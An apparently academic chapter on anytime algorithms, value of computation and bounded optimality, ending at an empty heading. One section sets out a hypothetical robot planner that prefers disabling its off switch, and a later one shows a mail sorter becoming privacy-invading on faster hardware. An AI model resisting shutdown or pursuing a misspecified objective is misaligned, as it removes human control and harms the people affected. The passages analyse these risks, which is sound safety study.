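Horvitz applied similar reasoning to an intensive-care patient with breathing trouble. An automated system has to decide whether to give a costly treatment, and a more precise estimate of the probability of disease would improve its decision. But the patient may deteriorate while the system computes, so Horvitz multiplied the value of the estimate by a factor that falls from one toward zero as time passes. The product rises and then falls, and the system should stop at its peak. When the factor fell slowly enough, the best method was a simulation that starts slowly but eventually becomes more precise.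 If the patient suddenly showed critical signs of poor oxygenation, the factor fell much faster, and a simplified model that gives a rough answer sooner was better. The curves were illustrative and did not come from patient data.

Fixing the running time in advance works badly when progress is unpredictable. Hansen and Zilberstein (2001), in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*, therefore designed a monitor that checks the current answer at intervals and decides whether to continue. A simple monitor continues as long as the expected gain from the next step alone exceeds the value lost by waiting for it. This rule is optimal if checking takes almost no time, expected gains shrink as quality rises, and the loss from each further step of delay never decreases.

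The one-step rule can stop a planner too early when progress pauses. Suppose an answer scores 50 now, would still score 50 after one more second, and would score 80 after two. Each second of delay subtracts 8 points. The monitor looks only one second ahead, compares 42 with 50, and stops. Waiting two seconds would have given a net score of 64.

Hansen and Zilberstein's better monitor takes all later decisions into account. Let U(q, t) be the utility of acting at time *t* on an answer of quality *q*. The value of being in that position, V(q, t), is the larger of two quantities, the utility of stopping and the average value of continuing:

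V(q, t) = max { U(q, t), Σ Pr(q′ | q, Δt) · V(q′, t + Δt) }

The sum runs over the possible qualities *q′* at the next check, and Δt is the time until then. At the last permitted moment the monitor can only stop, so the value there is U. Before the algorithm starts, the designer works backward from that point and records "stop" or "continue" for every combination of quality and time. During the run, the monitor only has to look up the answer. An extended version also chooses how long to wait between checks, because checking can take time.

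### Why monitoring stayed narrow

The probabilities in this calculation come from running the algorithm on many similar problems beforehand. Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein (2018), in *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction*, point out that this often means solving more than a thousand problems to completion, which can take days or weeks. If the problems are too hard, solving them to completion may be impossible. Changing the algorithm, the kind of problem or the system requires new measurements, and even a good average profile may be wrong for the problem at hand.

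Svegliato and colleagues replaced the profile with a curve fitted to the quality of the answers so far in the current run. They tested this on traveling salesman problems, where the goal is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities, in this case 50 to 90. A monitor that used the fitted curve to look several steps ahead lost between 1.1% and 1.6% of the achievable utility on average. Hansen and Zilberstein's monitor, using profiles measured in advance, lost between 1.8% and 3.7%.

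Monitors that looked only one step ahead did far worse, losing 14–37% with fitted curves and 34–57% with profiles, so looking further ahead mattered more than where the predictions came from. The researchers had deliberately set the time penalty so that neither stopping at once nor running to completion would be an easy answer, and a monitor helps less where one of those rules works.

Fitting a curve still requires the program to measure the quality of its answer during the run, which is often difficult. Hansen and Zilberstein give the example of two traveling salesman problems whose shortest tours have lengths 100 and 250. A tour of length 260 would be very poor for the first problem and nearly perfect for the second. The program cannot distinguish these cases from the tour's length alone, because it does not yet have the shortest tour for comparison.

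Some algorithms can calculate a limit on how far their current answer is from the best one. When ARA* looks for a short route, it divides the length of its current route by the lowest ordinary A* score among the places it still has to explore from. The shortest route cannot be shorter than that score unless the current route is already optimal. If the current route's length is 24 and the lowest score is 20, the route is at most 1.2 times as long as the shortest one. Likhachev and colleagues noted that anytime algorithms can rarely give such a guarantee.

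### Halting a search and halting an agent

In AI safety, interruption usually means that a person can stop an agent from acting. Interrupting an anytime planner only ends its deliberation, and a robot using the planner then carries out the plan it has. An emergency stop must keep the robot from carrying out the plan, and the robot must have no incentive to prevent the button from working.

Dean and Boddy's definition of an anytime algorithm covers how the quality of an answer depends on running time. It puts no limit on what the answer may recommend, so a planner that meets it can still recommend disabling an off switch. Suppose a delivery robot's planner gives a score of 1 for delivering a parcel and 0 for failing. There is a 10% chance that somebody will switch the robot off on the way, and the robot can prevent this by disabling its switch first, which lowers the score by 0.02. Driving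 straight to the office has an expected score of 0.90, while disabling the switch first has a score of 0.98.

An anytime planner might find the direct plan after one second and the plan to disable the switch after ten. A user could halt the search at any point after the first second and get a plan, and later plans would score higher on the planner's own measure. The planner would be working as an anytime algorithm should, even though the later plan would stop people from switching the robot off. A monitor would not correct this, because it weighs the same score against the time spent searching.

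To remove the incentive, the designer has to change the problem the planner solves. If the robot scored 1 whether it delivered the parcel or somebody switched it off, disabling the switch would only lower its score by 0.02. The planner would then choose the direct plan, whether or not it was an anytime algorithm.

An agent can also handle interruption badly without having any incentive to resist it. For example, a theorem prover that returns nothing until it has a complete proof loses all its work if someone halts it early. But it can't act to prevent the interruption, because all it can do is take steps in a proof.

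## Can a program work out whether more thinking is worth its cost?

The monitor of an anytime algorithm only decides when to stop one computation, whereas a chess program can move at once, look further into the move it currently prefers, or look into a rival move. In 1968 I. J. Good proposed that a chess program should choose among its possible computations by their expected benefit. According to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012), James Matheson published the same idea for decisions in general that year, adapting it from work on how much a decision maker should pay for information.

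The ideal behind this proposal is what Good later called type II rationality, in which an agent manages its thinking to maximize, on average, the value of its final action minus the value lost to the thinking that led to it. Russell and Subramanian judged that Good's own procedure for chess was nearly practical but fell far short of this ideal.

### What one computation is worth

In the late 1980s, Russell and Wefald turned the idea into a method by treating computations as actions that have values of their own. A computation changes nothing outside the program except by using up time, so its only benefit is that it may lead to a better choice. The value of computation is the expected improvement in the chosen action from one more computation, minus its cost. If the program will act right after computation *c*, the formula is:

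VOC₁(*c*) = E[maxᵢ μᵢ after *c*] − maxᵢ μᵢ now − cost(*c*)

Here μᵢ is the program's current estimate of what action *i* is worth, and E is the average over the possible results of the computation. The program runs the computation with the highest value and acts when none has a positive value.

Suppose action A is worth 10, and action B is equally likely to be worth 4 or 14. B is worth 9 on average, so a program that acts now picks A and gets 10. If it first finds out what B is worth, it picks B half the time and gets 14, and picks A the other half and gets 10, for an average of 12. Finding out gains 2 on average, so the program should do so only if the cost is less than 2.

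If B were worth 0 or 10, the program would be just as uncertain about its value, but no result could show that B was better than A. The computation would therefore not be worth running, however little time it took.

### Why looking one computation ahead fails

The subscript in VOC₁ marks a shortcut that Russell and Wefald called the single-step assumption. The formula values each computation as if it were the last. The full value of a computation also counts the benefit and cost of whatever the program would compute afterward, which is much harder to work out.

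Like the simplest monitor for an anytime planner, this one-step rule can stop too early. It does so when changing the choice would take more than one result. Suppose A is still worth 10, but B is now the sum of two unknown parts, each equally likely to be worth 0 or 6. B is worth 6 on average. Checking one part changes that estimate to 3 or 9. Both are below 10, so neither check can change the choice by itself, and the one-step rule picks A immediately if checking has any cost. But in one case out of four, both parts are worth 6 and B is worth 12, so checking both parts gains 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 on average.

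Hay and colleagues proved that the one-step rule can stop too early but never too late, because whenever it calls for a computation, an optimal program would also compute something. They also found that the rule's decision to stop is reliable if it would also stop in every position that further computation could reach. The two-part example doesn't meet this condition, because the rule would call for the second check if the first turned up a 6.

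### Othello with fewer positions

Russell and Wefald tested the method on Othello, a board game in which players capture discs by surrounding them. Their program, MGSS\*, repeatedly examined whichever position had the highest estimated value of computation, and played its best move once no further examination seemed worth the time. Its opponent used alpha-beta search, the standard method, which looks a fixed number of moves ahead and skips positions that provably can't affect the choice of move. Both programs scored positions by the same formula. *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989) reported that MGSS\* won soundly while examining far fewer positions, but also showed that the single-step assumption is "untenable in general".

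An improved version could examine the replies to a move one at a time, so it could drop a move after seeing only a few of them. *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013), an online copy of a paper from about 1990, gives the expected benefit of studying a move that is not the current favorite:

∫ from α to ∞ of p(x)(x − α) dx

In this formula, α is the value of the favorite and p(x) is the probability density of the other move's value after the computation. The expression has the same form as the house seller's expected gain from one more offer. Russell took the probabilities from statistics on earlier Othello positions.

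| Opponent | Games won by the improved program | Games won by alpha-beta | Positions examined by the improved program | Positions examined by alpha-beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-beta, 2 moves deep | 8 | 8 | 9,280 | 44,866 |
| Alpha-beta, 6 moves deep | 6 | 2 | 76,371 | 4,640,323 |

Against the deeper search, the program won while examining about one-sixtieth as many positions. But there were only eight games, and Russell called the results preliminary. He had also adjusted how heavily the program penalized time use, separately for each opponent, until it played at least as well as alpha-beta. The experiment shows that the program chose well which positions to examine, but it provides less evidence about whether the program could have found the right moment to stop without that tuning.

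Counting positions also makes the program look more efficient than it was. Frank points out in *Rational partial state-graph search* that a program can win with fewer positions without using less computing time. MGSS\* spent time estimating values, and its running time grew faster than the number of positions. The single-step assumption also forced MGSS\* to stop once no single position could change its move. Eric Baum and Warren Smith later designed a search that dropped this assumption.

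### Thinking as a decision process

Hay and colleagues put the whole problem into a standard mathematical form, the Markov decision process, which describes a series of choices whose results are partly random. In their metalevel version, the state *s* is the list of results the program has obtained so far. At each point it can run another computation at a cost *c*, or stop and take the action that looks best. The value of a state is the better of the two:

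V(s) = max { maxᵢ μᵢ(s), −c + max over computations of E[V(s′)] }

The state *s′* is *s* with the new result added. Hansen and Zilberstein's monitor solves an equation of the same form, but it tracks the quality of a single answer. The equation here covers the estimates for every action and also determines what to compute next.

Working backward through the two-part example with a cost of 0.1 per check gives the correct decision, which is to check the first part. If the first part is 6, stopping is worth 10 and checking the second part is worth −0.1 + 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 10 = 10.9. If the first part is 0, B can't beat A and the program stops with 10. Checking the first part is therefore worth −0.1 + 0.5 × 10.9 + 0.5 × 10 = 10.35, compared with 10 for acting at once.

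The same equation implies that an optimal program runs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. In the example, that limit is 0.5/0.1 = 5, and the program averages 1.5.

In an unlucky case, however, an optimal program can think for longer than the decision is worth. Suppose one action succeeds half the time, and another succeeds either one-third or two-thirds of the time, with equal probability. A success is worth 1, and each simulation of the second action subtracts 0.005 from the total. Knowing the second action's true rate would be worth 1/12, about as much as 17 simulations subtract. But after equal numbers of simulated successes and failures, the two possible rates are again equally likely, as they were at the start. If the first simulation was worth running, so is the next one, because the value already lost to simulations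 can't be recovered. The results can stay balanced for any number of simulations, though this quickly becomes very unlikely as the number grows. An optimal program would therefore sometimes break a sensible-sounding rule such as "never use more computation on a decision than it is worth".

Solving the equation exactly is feasible only for small problems, so Hay and colleagues proposed a "blinkered" rule. It looks any number of computations ahead but assumes they will all concern the same action. This is enough for the two-part example, where both checks concern B. They compared rules on 1,000 random problems with 25 actions each, over a wide range of penalties for computing, and the blinkered rule lost the least. The one-step rule stopped improving as the penalty shrank, because it soon reached a point where no single simulation could change its choice.

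They also tested a related method on Go with a 9×9 board. Pachi, a strong Go program, could evaluate moves by simulating thousands of games. It used a method called UCT to decide which moves to simulate, treating each simulation like a play on a slot machine. The comparison is poor because a losing play on a slot machine costs money, while a simulated loss takes no more computation than a simulated win and may be more informative. UCT therefore runs too few simulations of moves that look bad so far, and slot-machine methods have no rule for when to stop simulating. The modified program chose which immediate moves to simulate by using an upper limit on the value of the information, and saved unused simulations for later turns. It won 64% of 1,000 games against the original method when each side had 10,000 simulations per move. The advantage was smaller with far fewer or far more simulations.

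As in Othello, the researchers set the stopping threshold by trying several values and keeping the one that won most often. The modified program also used UCT for every move after the first in each simulated game. The theory covers only the immediate choice, and *A Stochastic Process Model of Classical Search* (2015) gives this as the reason the theory is not yet a full account of tree search.

### Learning when to think

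*Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that learns the value of computation from practice. Before costs, the benefit of a computation lies between two quantities that are easier to calculate. The lower one is the benefit if the program acts right after the computation, and the upper one is the benefit of learning everything. In the two-part example these are 0 and 0.5. The program estimates the benefit as a weighted average of these two and a third quantity, the benefit of learning everything relevant to the option under study, and then subtracts a multiple of the cost. It practices on many random problems and keeps the weights that give the highest reward.

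The first test measured only how well the program chose when to stop gathering evidence. The program had to predict which of two outcomes would occur, gaining 1 point if right and losing 1 if wrong. It could first gather up to 29 pieces of evidence, with a deduction from its score for each. The learned rule came within 5.2% of the optimal score at every deduction size, and scored 20.3% higher than the one-step rule on average.

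In the second test, the program chose among two to five options after up to 24 simulations. In the third, it planned a route through a branching tree of up to six steps and could reveal the reward at any point in exchange for a deduction from its score. The scores below are averages after deductions for computing, and the planning scores are per step.

| Rule for computing | Choosing an option | Planning a route |
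|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0.660 | Too slow to compute for larger trees |
| Blinkered | 0.656 | 0.368 |
| Learned | 0.654 | 0.392 |
| One-step | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| Compute as much as allowed | 0.20 | −1.740 |

The last row shows how much a stopping rule can matter, since unlimited thinking used far more computation than its gains justified. For planning, the researchers had to extend the blinkered rule, because one reward can affect many routes. On trees of two and three steps, where they could compute the optimum, the learned rule reached 98.4% of it.

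These tests did not count the time the program spent deciding what to compute, but a fourth one did. In it, an emergency manager has 24 hours to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate before a tornado. The penalty is 1 for evacuating a city and 20 for failing to evacuate one that the tornado hits hard. Each weather simulation covers one city and takes between 15 minutes and 16 hours. The program took a few milliseconds to choose the next simulation. Even when Callaway and colleagues counted each choice as 3.6 seconds, the manager had time for at most one fewer simulation and made better decisions than one who spread the simulations evenly. The manager used all the available time in either case, so this test supports using the method to choose computations, but the evidence for using it to decide when to stop comes only from the simpler tasks.

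### The regress

Deciding how long to think also takes computation, which has its own cost. In the first example, finding out about B was worth 2 and cost 1, for a net gain of 1. If calculating those figures had cost 1.5, the program would have done better to pick A straight away. It could try to work out beforehand whether the calculation is worth doing, but that takes another calculation, and so on without end.

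Managing one level of reasoning perfectly can therefore take more computation than it saves. Sezener (2018), in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, cites a proof by Lin and colleagues that optimal metareasoning is harder than optimal reasoning for a general class of problems. Sezener argues that with a good planner underneath, perfect metareasoning will often do worse than none, though a little can do better than either. Training a neural network involves a similar tradeoff. Random changes to the network are quick to make but rarely help, while the best possible change at each step takes very long to compute. Engineers generally do best with quick steps in roughly the right direction.

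*Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2003) proved that three basic forms of the problem are hard. The first is how to divide a fixed amount of time among several anytime algorithms. For example, a newspaper company has from midnight until 5 a.m. to improve its delivery routes in three cities, and it knows exactly how much any number of hours of computing would save in each city. With five hours, the best plan spends three on the first city and two on the second, and saves 2.5. With six hours, the best plan spends all six on the third city and saves 4. The extra hour changes the whole schedule because computing routes for the third city saves nothing until late.

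This problem is NP-hard in general, but it becomes easy if returns diminish from the start, the case Dean and Boddy's scheduling procedure handles. Conitzer and Sandholm object that real algorithms often have a setup phase with no improvement, or stall and then improve again after switching to a different technique.

The second problem is choosing which of several actions to evaluate when time is limited. It is NP-hard even if each action needs only one test and its value can only be −1, 0 or 1. The third is choosing which tests to run to identify a situation. For example, a robot at the edge of a floor may face a staircase, a hole or a canyon, and will be destroyed if it guesses wrong. If it has time for only one test, it should check whether it is indoors, because a "yes" would leave only the staircase. If it has time for two, it should first drop something into the gap and listen, then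 choose the second test based on what it hears. The best first test therefore depends on how many will follow, which makes the problem PSPACE-hard, a class researchers believe is even harder than NP.

Conitzer and Sandholm did not intend these results as an argument against metareasoning. The results concern worst cases and exact solutions, and they assume a fixed limit on computation rather than a penalty for using it. The difficulty also comes from having many computations to choose among, and the second problem is trivial when there is only one action to evaluate.

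### Ways out

The simplest way to handle the regress is to stop after one level. MGSS\* estimates the value of each computation by a fixed formula, without first working out whether the estimate is worth making. This works if the estimate takes much less time than the computation it controls. A few milliseconds are negligible beside a weather simulation that lasts hours, but may not be beside the examination of a single Othello position, which is the weakness Frank identified. Choosing carefully is also pointless if all computations are equally promising, so metareasoning needs computations that differ in value in some predictable way, as Furcy (1999) notes in a summary of Russell and Wefald's book *Do the Right Thing*.

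A designer can also do the work in advance by building a table like the one Hansen and Zilberstein's monitor consults. Hay and colleagues showed that for a choice between a known action and one with an unknown success rate, the time to build such a table grows with the square of 1/*c*, where *c* is the cost of a simulation. Halving *c* makes the table take about four times as long to build, so the approach suits critical decisions and simulations with a high *c*. Learning the rule through practice also takes time, but the program can reuse the result. Callaway and colleagues expect learning to be worthwhile where the same kind of decision comes up often.

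*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) describes a procedure that does not use values of computation. The program draws options at random, favoring those that prior knowledge suggests are good, and accepts each with a probability that depends on its utility. One parameter, which someone still has to choose, sets how selective the program is. In a simulation with a million options, raising this parameter led to better choices and longer searches, with diminishing returns. The number of options makes no difference if the proportion of good ones stays the same.

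In each case the regress ends because a designer answers the remaining question before the program runs. Bounded optimality makes this explicit because it is a standard for the whole program, including any rule the program uses to manage its thinking.

### Which rules proved usable

Exact type II rationality has proved usable only on very small problems. The one-step rule takes little computation and gave good results in Othello, but it is unreliable for deciding when to stop if changing a decision takes several results combined. Rules that look further ahead did better in every comparison here, whether a designer computed them in advance or a program learned them. Most of these comparisons used small artificial problems in which the program had an exact model of what its computations could reveal. There is no reason to suppose that such approximations are optimal in any sense, as Russell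 and Subramanian remark of earlier work in this field.

All these stopping rules also need a penalty for computing, measured in the same units as the value of the decision. The tornado manager had a fixed deadline and so didn't need one. In Othello and Go, the researchers adjusted the penalty by trial until the program won, which is possible when thousands of games are easy to run and each has a clear winner. Researchers can seldom test a robot or an office assistant this way.

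The other input is the program's score for each action, and a wrong objective does more harm here than in a blind search. Suppose a program picks rules for a telephone help desk, and its current rule closes 12 calls an hour. Hanging up after two minutes is equally likely to close 4 or 18, depending on whether angry callers ring back. The average is 11, so the program would not adopt the rule untested, but testing it has an expected gain of 0.5 × 6 = 3 calls an hour. Testing a polite new script that would close between 10 and 12 gains nothing. The program therefore tests hanging up first, and the fewer resources the test takes, the stronger the case for running it.

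## What is bounded optimality, and does it make an agent safer?

The rules a program uses to manage its thinking also take time to run. Russell and Subramanian therefore judged the program as a whole. They asked which program, on a given machine, does best on average over all the situations the agent may meet, after accounting for all the time it spends thinking.

### From the best action to the best program

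They compared four standards that AI researchers could aim for:

- Perfect rationality: at every moment, the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility.
- Calculative rationality: the agent eventually works out which action would have been best when it started thinking.
- Metalevel rationality: for each decision, the agent runs the best possible series of computations and then acts.
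- Bounded optimality: the agent runs the program with the highest expected utility of all the programs its machine can run.

A calculatively rational chess program that searches every line to the end of the game would eventually find the perfect move, but in a tournament its clock would run out first and it would lose. Metalevel rationality runs into the regress, because finding the best series of computations also takes computation. Bounded optimality avoids these problems because a finite machine can run only a finite number of programs, and at least one of them must score highest.

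The formal definition starts with an agent function, *f*, which gives the agent's action at each moment for everything it has perceived so far. The action may be to do nothing while the program is still thinking. When a machine *M* runs a program *l*, the result is one such function, written Agent(*l*, *M*). The feasible functions are those that some program can produce on that machine:

Feasible(M) = { f : f = Agent(l, M) for some program l that M can run }

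Feasibility is a much stricter condition than computability, because it requires a program running on *M* to give the right output on time, not just eventually.

Let V be the expected utility of the resulting history, averaged over the environments **E** that the agent might face. The perfectly rational agent function and the bounded-optimal program are then:

f_opt = argmax over all f of V(f, **E**)

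l_opt = argmax over programs l that M can run of V(l, M, **E**)

"Argmax" means the item that gives the highest value. Both definitions maximize the same quantity, the first over all conceivable behavior and the second only over behavior the machine can produce. In most environments, the machine cannot produce f_opt.

A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory can hold 2 to the power of 2²⁶ different programs. Few of them play legal chess, but at least one has the best expected result against a given group of grandmasters. Russell and Subramanian did not know which one, so they studied a much simpler machine instead.

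### Three procedures and a deadline

The simpler machine works in episodes, each of which ends when it acts. Its program is a fixed sequence of decision procedures. Each procedure takes a known time and recommends an action with a known expected reward, called the procedure's quality. When the deadline arrives or the sequence ends, the machine takes the action recommended by the highest-quality procedure it has finished.

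In one example, a designer has three procedures: a quick one with quality 0.2 that takes 2 seconds, a medium one with quality 0.5 that takes 5 seconds, and a slow one with quality 0.7 that takes 7 seconds. If the designer knows the deadline, the best program is the single highest-quality procedure that fits, which is the medium one for a deadline of 5 seconds and the slow one for 7 seconds or more. If there is no deadline but each second reduces the value of the result by *c*, the best program is the procedure with the highest quality minus *c* times its running time. When *c* is 0.05, the three procedures score 0.10, 0.25 and 0.35, so the slow one is best.

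Running several procedures in sequence helps only when the deadline is uncertain. Suppose it is equally likely to fall at any time between 0 and 10 seconds, and a signal tells the machine when it arrives. A program that runs all three procedures in order finishes the quick one after 2 seconds and the medium one after 7, but would need 14 seconds to finish the slow one. The deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds with probability 0.5 and after 7 seconds with probability 0.3, so the program's value is:

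V = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25

The same calculation gives the values of other programs:

| Program | Procedures finish after | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 2 seconds | 0.16 |
| Medium | 5 seconds | 0.25 |
| Slow | 7 seconds | 0.21 |
| Quick, medium | 2 and 7 seconds | 0.25 |
| Quick, slow | 2 and 9 seconds | 0.21 |
| Quick, medium, slow | 2, 7 and 14 seconds | 0.25 |

Several programs tie for the highest possible score, 0.25, so a machine can have more than one bounded-optimal program. Running the quick procedure first protects against an early deadline but delays the medium procedure by two seconds, and in this example the gain and the loss are both 0.1.

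With more procedures, checking every sequence soon becomes impractical. Russell and Subramanian proved that some optimal sequence always runs its procedures in order of increasing quality, so the designer only has to decide which ones to include. For 40 procedures, that still leaves about a trillion possibilities. Their algorithm avoids checking them all by adding one procedure at a time. If a procedure finishes at time *t*, it raises the quality of the answer in every case where the deadline comes later than *t*. In the example, the quick procedure is worth 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Adding the medium one raises the quality by 0.3 in 30% of cases, which adds 0.09 and again gives a total of 0.25. The algorithm stores the best value for each combination of last procedure and finishing time, then uses these values to build longer sequences.

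### Sorting the mail

Russell and Subramanian applied the method to a simulated mail sorter, which reads the postal code on each letter and sends it to a bin. The machine must finish with one letter before the next arrives. A letter scores 1 in the right bin and 0 in the wrong one. The machine can also reject a letter immediately, for a score in between.

The sorter could use 40 neural networks, with running times from 1 to 40 units. Accuracy rose with running time *t* as 1 − e^(−0.9t), so a network that ran for one unit was right 59% of the time and one that ran for three was right 93%. An existing sorter used one network on a chip. In the simulation, the best sequence of networks beat the best single network by about 7% at six letters a minute, the rate at which both performed best. Much of the advantage at slower rates came from rejecting fewer letters, because a fast network almost always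 had some answer ready. The sequence's performance also fell less when the time between letters varied more.

The gain came from running a better program on the same hardware. But the proof of optimality covers only sequences of the networks supplied, and it assumes the designer knows each network's accuracy and how often letters arrive.

Russell and Subramanian partly relaxed this assumption by letting the designer learn the procedures from examples. Suppose each learned procedure is within ε of the best one with the same running time, and the designer's estimate of its quality is off by at most δ. The resulting program then loses at most ε + 2δ compared with the bounded-optimal one. δ counts twice because the designer may overrate the chosen sequence and underrate the better one.

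### When the machine or the deadline changes

Strict bounded optimality ties a program to one exact machine, so a small hardware upgrade can make another program optimal. Computer scientists avoid a similar problem when they compare algorithms by ignoring constant factors in running time. Russell and Subramanian did the same with asymptotic bounded optimality. A program *l* meets this standard if there are constants *k* and n₀ such that, for every rival program l′ and every level of complexity *n* above n₀:

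V\*(l, kM, n) ≥ V\*(l′, M, n)

Here V\* is a program's lowest value in any environment of complexity *n*, and *kM* is the same machine made *k* times faster. The program may lose to a rival on equal hardware, but it must do at least as well as the rival once its own machine is *k* times faster. In their words, such a program is "basically along the right lines". The standard is weak if *k* is enormous. Ordinary optimal algorithms, such as the fastest kinds of sorting algorithm, are a special case in which only a correct answer has value, and that value falls the longer the answer takes.

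They also wanted a universal program, one that would work under any kind of time pressure. They built it by running the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then 2, 4, 8 and so on. This doubling scheme is slower by at most a factor of four. With the three procedures above, the universal program does nothing for the first deadline, runs the quick procedure for each of the next two, and runs the slow one for the fourth. On the original machine the slow procedure would finish after 11 seconds, which is too late, so the program is worth only 0.16. On a machine four times faster, it has the quick answer after 0.5 seconds and the slow answer after 2.75 seconds, so it is never behind the optimal program running on the original machine.

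The universal program also needs a rule for when to stop. It stops at the deadline if a signal announces it. If there is no deadline but each second carries a penalty, the program's answers alone don't determine whether it should continue, because that also depends on the size of the penalty. Russell and Subramanian therefore have it stop when its answer reaches an aspiration level, which they set to the quality that the optimal program for that penalty would reach. At a penalty of 0.05 per second, the optimal program is the slow procedure, so the aspiration level is 0.7, the highest quality available.

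This uses Simon's aspiration level for a different purpose. Simon's house seller set one because working out the best price was too difficult. Here the designer has already worked out the best result and gives it to the program as a target. The program stops when it reaches that target, which is no lower than what an optimizer would aim for.

### Why it did not become AI's working foundation

Russell and Subramanian suggested that AI could be "usefully characterized as the study of bounded optimality", but acknowledged that this claim might not last. They had presented only very simple agents, and they expected that strict bounded optimality would be hard to achieve across a wider range of programs.

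Das (2006), in *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems*, agreed with the goal and explained why it is so hard to reach. Designing the best program is usually an intractable problem itself, though the designer has to solve it only once, whereas a metareasoning agent faces a similar problem at every decision. Which program is best also depends on the problems the agent will face, and the designer has to guess those. If letters arrive twice as fast as the designer of a mail sorter expected, a different sequence of networks may be best.

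Learning makes both difficulties worse. Das imagines an agent that must predict a yes-or-no outcome 100 times, gaining a point for each correct prediction and learning the true answer after each one. Updating all its beliefs exactly by the rules of probability would take too much computation, and there are many workable shortcuts. Even with an exact limit on computing power, no shortcut is clearly best across all the kinds of data the agent might meet. If an agent has several jobs, the best program for the whole set may also not be the best for any single job.

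Das suggested that designers give up on proof, use the best known program for the problem, test it on realistic tasks, and ask whether they would let it make decisions for them. This is sound engineering advice, but engineers can follow it without the theory of bounded optimality.

Machine learning then made little use of the idea. Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues observe in *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (2021) that standard learning problems seldom include strict or explicit limits on computing time. The usual algorithms also follow a mostly fixed course, with few points where they could choose what to compute next. Automated machine learning looks like a better fit, because its programs must choose among learning methods and their settings within a time limit. But Hüllermeier and colleagues had the impression that existing tools do not make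 these choices in a provably optimal way.

Another reason is that machines kept growing more powerful, and a researcher who can expect a much larger machine next year has less reason to look for the best program for this year's. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) attributes recent breakthroughs in AI to an exponential increase in computation, together with far more data. The language model GPT-3 learned from over 400 billion tokens, or pieces of text, which would take a person more than 5,000 years to say without a break. Adding data was often easier and more effective than building in better assumptions. Russell and Subramanian speculated that designs meeting the asymptotic standard would hold up over a fairly wide range of machine speeds, but they did not prove it.

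### Fixed hardware: the human brain

People can't upgrade their brains in this way, and psychologists have used the theory more than engineers have. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) applies bounded optimality to human thought under the name resource rationality. Using this approach, a psychologist assumes that a mental process makes the best possible use of limited time and computing power, works out what behavior would follow, and compares it with what people do.

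The approach addresses a problem in earlier research. Experiments had shown that people systematically violate logic, probability theory and expected utility theory, so psychologists could no longer explain behavior by assuming perfect rationality. Saying that people have bounded rationality explained too little, because infinitely many mental processes fit that description. Requiring the best process within specified limits narrows the possibilities to a few.

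Griffiths uses Rubik's Cube to show how an agent's limits affect its solution. With a very large table of answers, a computer can solve any position in at most 20 moves. The fastest human solvers need around 50, but their method suits human memory much better because it fits in a short booklet and relies on intermediate goals, such as finishing one side first.

A weakness of resource-rational models is that the researcher also chooses the limits. Russell (2017) remarked in *Defining Intelligence* that, with enough assumptions, one can show that people's apparent mistakes come from a well-designed program. A resource-rational model is therefore more convincing if its limits come from independent measurements of memory or speed than if the researcher adjusts them until the behavior looks optimal.

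### A faster machine and a harmful procedure

The utility function is the important part of the definition for safety. Russell and Subramanian describe it as "external to the agent", meaning that it defines the problem the designer has to solve. The agent may contain no representation of it. The mail sorter, for example, runs its networks in a fixed order, which the designer chose because it scores highest. Anything the utility function leaves out has no effect on which program the designer chooses.

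Suppose the three procedures belong to a mail sorter with a five-second deadline. The slow procedure gets its accuracy by scanning through the envelope and reading the letter inside. The utility function counts only whether letters reach the right bins. If it also counted the senders' privacy, it would subtract 0.6 from the slow procedure's score, leaving a true value of 0.1.

On the original machine, the slow procedure takes seven seconds and misses the deadline, so the bounded-optimal program is the medium procedure, whose measured and true values are both 0.5. On a machine twice as fast, the slow procedure takes 3.5 seconds and becomes the bounded-optimal program. The measured value rises to 0.7, but the true value falls to 0.1. The same happens on any machine at least 1.4 times as fast as the original, or with a new algorithm that speeds up the slow procedure by that much. The senders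 were protected only because the slow procedure happened to miss the deadline on the original machine.

A slow machine could just as easily have caused the harm, because limiting computation excludes any procedure that takes too long, whether or not it is harmful. If the medium procedure read the letters and the slow one only studied the envelope more carefully, the five-second deadline would force the sorter to invade people's privacy, and a faster machine would let it use the slow procedure instead.

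Under the uncertain deadline, the program that runs all three procedures ties for the highest value on the original machine, where the slow procedure never finishes. A designer could test it there for years without seeing it act on the contents of a letter. On a machine twice as fast, the same program finishes the slow procedure after seven seconds and acts on its result in 30% of episodes. The design method gives the designer no reason to leave out the slow procedure, because adding a higher-scoring procedure to the end of a sequence never lowers the sequence's value.

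The guarantee for learned procedures doesn't help either, because it covers errors in estimating a procedure's score, and the letter-reading procedure's true score is 0.7. More accurate estimates would only make the designer more confident in choosing it.

A designer could rely on limited computation for safety if nobody could change the machine and every harmful program were known to be too slow. The second condition is easy to check for three procedures but hopeless to check for all the programs that fit in 8 megabytes, and someone would have to repeat the check after every improvement in hardware or algorithms.

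Limits on computation can lead to better behavior, as in a result from game theory that Russell and Subramanian mention. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Over a fixed number of rounds, players with unlimited reasoning betray each other every time. Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that players with limited memory can reach an almost fully cooperative equilibrium, in which neither gains by switching strategy. But each player is still trying to get the highest score, and the result holds only if their memory is small enough relative to the number of rounds, so it gives no reason to expect cooperation from a player with more memory.

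### Russell's turn to uncertain objectives

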